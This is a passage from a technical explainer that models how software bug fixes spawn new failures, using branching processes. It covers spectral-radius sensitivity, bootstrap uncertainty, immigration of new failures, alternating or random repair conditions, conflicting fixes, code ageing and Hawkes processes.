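In the long run, 43% of new failures are minor ones caused by fixing other minor failures. Preventing all of them would only lower ρ from 1.165 to about 1.04, so the backlog would still grow. Cutting the minor-to-catastrophic entry from 0.05 to below 0.0133 brings ρ below 1, even though it prevents fewer than four catastrophic failures per 100 minor fixes.

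Sensitivities apply only to small changes. The sensitivity rises from 3.61 to 6 as the entry falls, so using 3.61 for the whole reduction would give a target of 0.004 instead of 0.0133. For a large change, recalculating ρ is safer.

The best entry to reduce also depends on how much effort each reduction takes. If a team can cut any entry by the same percentage with equal effort, it should choose the catastrophic-to-catastrophic entry, where a 31% cut is enough, over the minor-to-catastrophic entry, which needs a 73% cut. If the effort depends on the number of failures prevented, the difference is smaller. For every 100 fixes in the long-run mix, the team would have to prevent about three catastrophic failures caused by minor fixes, or about four caused by catastrophic fixes. Changing only the catastrophic-to-minor entry would require preventing about 35 minor failures.

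Success is also harder to prove for some entries than for others. By the 3/n rule, showing that the minor-to-catastrophic entry is below 0.0133 takes about 225 minor fixes with no catastrophic offspring. Even if the true rate were 0.005, well within the target, the team would have only a 32% chance of seeing none in 225 fixes. For the catastrophic-to-catastrophic entry, five fixes with no catastrophic offspring would be enough to show that the entry is below 0.625.

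An entry can matter even if ρ has a low sensitivity to it. In the earlier example where nobody could repair a catastrophic failure, ρ had zero sensitivity to the minor-to-catastrophic entry, but that entry determined the chance of a catastrophe.

### From uncertain entries to an uncertain ρ

The counts behind M vary by chance, and *resampling* shows how much ρ varies with them. From its 400 minor fixes, the team draws 400 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It does the same with the 20 catastrophic fixes. Each fix keeps all its offspring, which preserves any clustering. The team then recalculates M and ρ, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the ρ values.

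For system A, if the numbers of offspring follow Poisson distributions, this range is roughly 0.9 to 1.5, and ρ is below 1 in about 12% of the draws, so the estimate of 1.165 is not enough to conclude that the backlog will grow. About 90% of the variance comes from the catastrophic-to-catastrophic entry. ρ is five times as sensitive to the minor-to-catastrophic entry, but the team has 20 times as many fixes to estimate that entry from. To narrow the range, the team should follow up more fixes of catastrophic failures.

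Resampling fails for an entry with a count of zero, because every draw gives zero again. Suppose the team had made only 100 minor fixes, none with catastrophic offspring, and the other entries were as before. With those other entries held fixed, ρ would be 0.9 in every draw. One remedy is to draw the zero entry from an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, where n is the number of minor fixes. The 95th percentile of this distribution is about 3/n. With n = 100, about 26% of the draws exceed 0.0133 and so put ρ above 1.

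Errors in tracing, late discoveries and misjudged severity affect every draw in the same way, so resampling cannot reveal them. The team can instead repeat the whole calculation with different assumptions, such as a short and a long tail for F(t), and see whether ρ stays on the same side of 1.

A point estimate near 1 is therefore not enough to tell whether the true value is above or below 1. With the same uncertainty as in system A, about 42% of the draws would be above 1 if the estimate were 0.97. The estimate would have to fall to about 0.75 for that share to drop to 5%.

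The first few generations would not show whether ρ is above 1 either. Starting from 100 failures in the long-run mix, the expected number after ten generations is 74 if ρ is 0.97 and 134 if it is 1.03. Four times as many fixes would halve the range for system A, to about 1.02 to 1.31, just enough to establish growth. If the true value were 1.03, the team would need about 100 times the current number, or 40,000 minor and 2,000 catastrophic fixes, and M would probably change before the team finished collecting them.

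## When fixes interact or the matrix changes over time

The theorem that repair ends if ρ is at most 1 assumes that no failures arrive from outside, that M never changes, and that fixes have independent results. Most real projects violate all three assumptions. Some violations only change what convergence means, while others make ρ the wrong quantity to calculate.

### New failures from outside

Developers usually add features while they fix failures, and AI developers add new capabilities. Suppose that this work adds an average of b failures per generation, where b is a row with one number for each type. Probabilists call such arrivals *immigration*. The expected numbers then follow

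E[Zₙ₊₁] = E[Zₙ]M + b

If ρ is below 1, they settle at the row z that satisfies z = zM + b, which is

z = b(I − M)⁻¹

This is the formula for the total size of a chain, with b in place of the starting backlog. At any time, the team is working on the latest arrivals, the offspring of the arrivals before them, the second-generation offspring of the arrivals before those, and so on. *On aggregation of multitype Galton-Watson branching processes with immigration* (2017) uses the same sum to describe the whole long-run distribution and credits the result to Quine.

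If new features add ten minor failures per generation to system B (ρ ≈ 0.537), the expected backlog settles at 16.7 minor and 0.42 catastrophic failures. If they also add one catastrophic failure per generation, the expected backlog rises to 25 minor and 1.9 catastrophic failures.

The backlog can still be empty at times. With one failure type, m = 0.8, and an average of one arrival per generation, the expected number of failures under repair is 5. If arrivals and offspring follow Poisson distributions, the team has nothing to fix in about 5% of generations.

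Immigration makes the count ratio even less informative. Once system B's backlog is steady, the ratio of expected counts is 1, the same as for a process at the threshold. To find ρ, the team has to separate new arrivals from the offspring of fixes.

Permanently hidden failures can also accumulate while the backlog stays steady. In the earlier example with cleaner fixes, where developers find half of the hidden failures, each initial visible failure leaves an average of 0.46 permanently hidden ones. Ten new visible failures per generation therefore add an average of 4.6 permanently hidden failures per generation, and the total grows without limit.

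A backlog can stay level while the fixes get worse if arrivals also fall. With one type, the expected backlog is 20 with 10 arrivals per generation and m = 0.5, and also 20 with 1 arrival and m = 0.95. *Asymptotic behavior of a multi-type nearly critical Galton--Watson processes with immigration* (2013) describes this balance for processes that drift toward the threshold as arrivals become rarer. A mature project with few new features could be in this position.

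### Good and bad generations

The quality of fixes can vary with deadlines, staff and tools. Suppose there is one type of failure, and m alternates between 0.5 in calm generations and 1.6 in rushed ones. Every two generations multiply the expected number of failures by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so it goes from 100 to 50, then 80, 40 and 64. The process is certain to die out, even though the arithmetic mean of m is 1.05. Long-run growth depends instead on the *geometric mean*, which is √0.8, or about 0.89.

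The geometric mean also decides the outcome if a coin toss determines whether each generation is calm or rushed. The expected number after 100 generations, averaged over all possible sequences of tosses, is 100 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 13,000, but for a sequence with 50 calm and 50 rushed generations it is only 0.0014. A few sequences with many rushed generations account for the huge average.

A geometric mean above 1 doesn't guarantee survival. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 individuals whose mean offspring was 0.76 with probability 0.33 and 1.16 otherwise. The geometric mean was about 1.009, but about a quarter of the populations died out within 100 generations. With the geometric mean held at 0.95, more populations were still alive after 100 generations when conditions varied more,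 although all would eventually die out. A team with a deadline therefore needs to know how much m varies as well as its geometric mean.

Shared conditions also make the chains in a backlog dependent, because all the fixes in a rushed generation are riskier. Multiplying the chains' chances of avoiding a catastrophic failure then gives the wrong answer. Suppose m is 0.8 and the mean number of catastrophic failures per fix is 0.002 in half of all projects and 0.018 in the other half. The average is 0.01, as in the earlier example, but the chance of at least one catastrophic failure from a backlog of 100 is about 81% instead of 99%, because projects with the lower rate often have none.

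### Two teams that take turns

With several types, even the geometric mean of the spectral radii can be wrong. Suppose that two teams take turns repairing a program with interface failures and database failures. When the first team fixes an interface failure, it causes two database failures, but its database fixes cause none. The second team's database fixes each cause two interface failures, and its interface fixes cause none. The matrices, with semicolons between rows, are

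M₁ = (0, 2; 0, 0) and M₂ = (0, 0; 2, 0)

Both matrices have ρ = 0, so either team alone would clear any backlog within two generations. If the teams alternate, starting with the first, one interface failure becomes two database failures, then four interface failures, then eight database failures, doubling every generation. *Polynomial Norms* (2017) uses the same pair of matrices to show that a changing system can be unstable even if each matrix alone is stable.

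When the matrix changes, the expected numbers depend on the product of all the matrices so far, as *Central limit theorem for a critical multi-type branching process in random environment* (2020) states:

E[Zₙ] = Z₀M₀M₁…Mₙ₋₁

The growth rate of these products, called the *Lyapunov exponent*, replaces ρ. It is the limit, as n grows, of 1/n times the natural logarithm of the product's largest row sum. If the matrices are random, the definition averages the logarithm over the possible sequences. The exponent equals ln ρ for a fixed matrix, the average of ln m for one type, and ln 2 for the alternating teams.

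Morand states the corresponding extinction theorem, which comes from Athreya and Karlin and from Kaplan. If the exponent is negative, the process is certain to end, and if it is positive, the process has a positive chance of lasting forever. The theorem requires that conditions vary without a long-term trend and that matrix entries stay between two fixed positive numbers. It doesn't cover the two teams because their matrices contain zeros. *Multitype branching processes in random environments with not strictly positive expectation matrices* (Orgoványi and Simon, 2024) extends the result to many matrices with zeros.

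The order of the matrices matters as well as how often each occurs. If a coin toss decides which team works next, the backlog is empty as soon as the same team works twice in a row, so repair is certain to end. Yet the average of M₁ and M₂ is (0, 1; 1, 0), so starting from one failure, the expected number of failures stays at 1.

Alternating between teams can also help. Suppose that when the first team fixes an interface failure, it causes 2 new interface failures on average, and when it fixes a database failure, it causes 0.1 new database failures. For the second team, these two numbers are swapped. Each team's matrix has ρ = 2, but if the teams alternate, the expected number of failures of each type falls to a fifth every two generations.

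The first example has a counterpart in ecology. *When can a population spreading across sink habitats persist?* (Benaim, Lobry and colleagues, 2023) analyses populations that would each die out if isolated. If growth rates vary over time and individuals move between habitats, the combined population can grow exponentially.

*Lyapunov exponents for branching processes in a random environment* (2014) calls calculating a Lyapunov exponent "a notoriously difficult problem". A team can estimate the exponent by multiplying a long simulated sequence of matrices. A guarantee that covers every possible order requires the *joint spectral radius*, the growth factor in the worst order. *Polynomial Norms* notes that no algorithm can always decide whether this radius is at most 1, even for two matrices.

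A simpler test, using weighted row sums, sometimes works. With a weight of ten for catastrophic failures, system B's sums are 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose that before a deadline its matrix becomes (0.4, 0.03; 5, 0.3), with weighted sums of 0.7 and 0.8. Every sum is at most 0.8 under the same weights, so the expected weighted total falls by at least 20% per generation, whatever order the two matrices occur in. The test fails with any choice of weights for the two teams that double the backlog.

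### Fixes that help or hinder each other

One fix may remove several failures with a common cause. If 40 fixes clear a backlog of 100 failures and each fix causes 0.8 new ones, the next generation has 32 failures, compared with 80 with one fix per failure. The team can represent this by dividing offspring per fix by the average number of failures that a fix removes, here 2.5. This average may fall as the backlog shrinks, because fewer of the remaining failures share a cause.

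Two fixes may also work separately but conflict when combined. A batch of n fixes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so conflicts grow faster than the batch. Suppose that each fix alone causes an average of 0.5 failures, and each pair causes one more with probability 0.005. The mean number of new failures per fix is then

0.5 + 0.0025(n − 1)

This is about 0.75 for a batch of 100 and about 1.25 for a batch of 300, so the backlog of 100 shrinks while the backlog of 300 grows to about 374. A matrix estimated from small batches would wrongly predict that both clear. If conflicts arise only between fixes made at the same time, the developers can avoid the growth by working in smaller batches.

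When rates depend on the number of failures present, the process is *density-dependent*. Conflicts between fixes make large backlogs worse, but density can also limit growth. *Microscopic model of software bug dynamics* (Challet and Le Du, 2003) presents a model with such a limit. The model divides a program into parts, each with the same number of subparts, and each subpart either works or has a bug. Users report faulty parts, and a programmer reviews all the subparts of each reported part, fixing each buggy one with probability φ and breaking each working one with probability β.

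Take a part with 20 subparts, φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, values from their simulations. If one subpart has a bug, the review leaves an expected 0.1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2 bugs, so a branching model fitted to nearly clean parts would have m = 2 and predict growth. If ten subparts have bugs, the review leaves an expected 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, which is a decline to a fifth. A part with many bugs has few working subparts left to break, so the number of bugs fluctuates around 2. (The paper's formula for this level gives 10, because it treats φ as the probability that a bug survives, contrary to the paper's own definition.)

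A part becomes free of bugs only by chance. With these values, a review leaves all 20 subparts working with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, regardless of how many were buggy before. If every patch is accepted, a part needs about eight reviews on average to become clean. With 10 subparts it would need about three, and with 40 about 68. A clean part stays clean because nobody reports it, unless users report imaginary bugs and programmers change the code without checking. Bugs introduced this way would count as immigration in the branching model.

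Challet and Le Du used the model to compare open-source projects, whose users always run the latest version, with closed-source projects that release at intervals. Closed-source users keep reporting bugs in the old release while programmers work on the next one, so useful reports soon run out. The time to remove all bugs increased roughly in proportion to the interval between releases. Closed-source projects could still remove all their bugs first if they had better programmers.

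They also simulated the growth of Linux, assuming all new code starts out completely buggy. With φ = 0.8, the number of bugs per part declined steadily at β = 0.05 but fluctuated widely at β = 0.15. Because Linux is known to be stable, they concluded that its programmers' skill must exceed some minimum. They did not measure φ or β, so the simulation shows that a threshold can exist but not how close Linux is to it.

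### Does repair make later repairs riskier?

A matrix may also worsen steadily. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied more than 20 releases of OS/360, an IBM operating system. Their fitted curve for the share of modules that programmers worked on in each release rose from 14% at the first release to 62% at the twentieth. They used this share as a measure of complexity but admitted that it was inadequate. The share could also have risen because later releases contained more ambitious changes.

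They argue that each repair changes the program's structure and leaves the documentation less accurate, so the next programmer understands the code less well and makes more mistakes. Teams under pressure also tend to remove a fault's symptoms instead of its cause. Lehman (1980) added that hardware manufacturers make major changes by redesigning the product and building a new model, while programmers usually add new capabilities to an existing structure without redesigning the whole program.

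Belady and Lehman also labelled faults by ancestry, distinguishing those left over from those introduced by each round of repair. The number of possible labels doubles every round and reaches 64 by the seventh, even if the total number of faults stays constant. They treated this as growing complexity, but in the branching model ancestry matters only if faults with different histories have different offspring.

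Another of their models shows what happens when errors also increase with size. A team works h hours a week, each repair takes R hours, and each hour of work introduces F errors, so RF is the mean number of new errors per repair, the m of the one-type model. A program with s modules also acquires Ds further errors a week, which is immigration in proportion to size. The program can grow only until repairs take up all the team's time, at

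s = h(1 − RF)/(RD)

Suppose h is 1,000, R is 5, F is 0.04 and D is 0.01. Then RF is 0.2 and growth stops at 16,000 modules. If ageing doubles F, the limit falls to 12,000, and a program already larger than that accumulates errors faster than the team can fix them. Cutting the team has a similar effect.

Ageing is most dangerous when new failures keep arriving. Suppose m starts at 0.5 and rises by 3% per generation, passing 1 after 24 generations. With no arrivals, a backlog of 100 has an expected size of about 0.02 by then, so it has almost certainly cleared. With ten arrivals per generation, the backlog grows slowly at first.

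| Generation (illustrative) | m | Expected backlog with 10 arrivals per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 51 |
| 30 | 1.21 | 218 |

The opposing argument is that developers can reverse this trend. Under Belady and Lehman's own law, disorder increases "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". In another paper from 1980, Lehman wrote that immutable laws of nature do not govern the evolution of programs, because people make the changes. Better tests can lower the entries of M by catching a fix's side effects before release, and a redesign can make the code easier to understand.

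A redesign also introduces failures of its own. Suppose a project has m = 0.9 and ten arrivals per generation, which gives a steady backlog of 100. A redesign would add 200 failures at once but lower m to 0.5, which would bring the steady backlog down to 20. The project would have more failures to fix at first, but after seven generations it would have had fewer in total than without the redesign.

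Recent evidence suggests that code often deteriorates, but not always. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 AI coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs and measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' programs, compared with 53% of 473 repositories written mostly by people, over the commits sampled from those repositories.

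Instructions to write cleaner code lowered the initial erosion in the agents' code, but in most cases erosion still increased afterwards. One model, GPT 5.4, improved its code over time when told which bad habits to avoid. However, Orlanski and colleagues measured code quality after new features were added, so their results don't show how many new failures a fix causes in eroded code. To test Belady and Lehman's claim directly, researchers would have to estimate M at several ages of the same project.

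### Hawkes processes

If a team knows when each failure was found but not which fix caused it, it can use a *multivariate Hawkes process*, in which events of several types occur in continuous time and each one temporarily raises the rate of later events. The rate of type-j events is a baseline bⱼ plus hᵢⱼ(t) for every earlier event of type i, where t is the time since that event. hᵢⱼ typically decreases as t grows. The area under it, Kᵢⱼ, is the mean number of type-j events that one type-i event directly triggers.

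*Hawkes graphs* (2016) shows that the generations of triggered events form a multi-type Galton–Watson process with matrix K. The stability condition is again that K's spectral radius is below 1. The long-run rates are then b(I − K)⁻¹. *Diffusive Limit of Hawkes Driven Order Book Dynamics With Liquidity Migration* (2025) gives this formula in transposed form for orders on a financial market. If K equals system B's matrix and ten minor failures arrive from outside each month, the team will find an average of 16.7 minor and 0.42 catastrophic failures a month.

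K and M count the same failures at different moments. An entry of M counts the offspring per type-i failure, whether or not that failure is found, so it includes the factor dᵢ. An entry of K counts only the offspring that are eventually found, per type-i failure found, so it has the factor dⱼ instead. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, so an estimate of K also gives ρ.

A Hawkes process is better when discovery times are well recorded, delays vary and tracing causes takes too much work. A branching model is better when the team can trace causes or when many failures appear at once. *Mixing properties for multivariate Hawkes processes* (2023) specifies the standard version of the Hawkes process, in which events of different types never occur at the same moment and the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution. This version would fit poorly if one fix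 in a hundred caused ten failures and the rest caused none.

Timing alone also cannot prove causation. A Hawkes process fitted to the Log4j dates would probably count the two older defects as offspring of the first vulnerability, although no fix had caused them. A new release that brings in many users could cause the same error, because reports would cluster even if every fix were perfect. The team can reduce this error by letting the baseline rate vary with releases and the number of users, and by tracing a sample of failures by hand.
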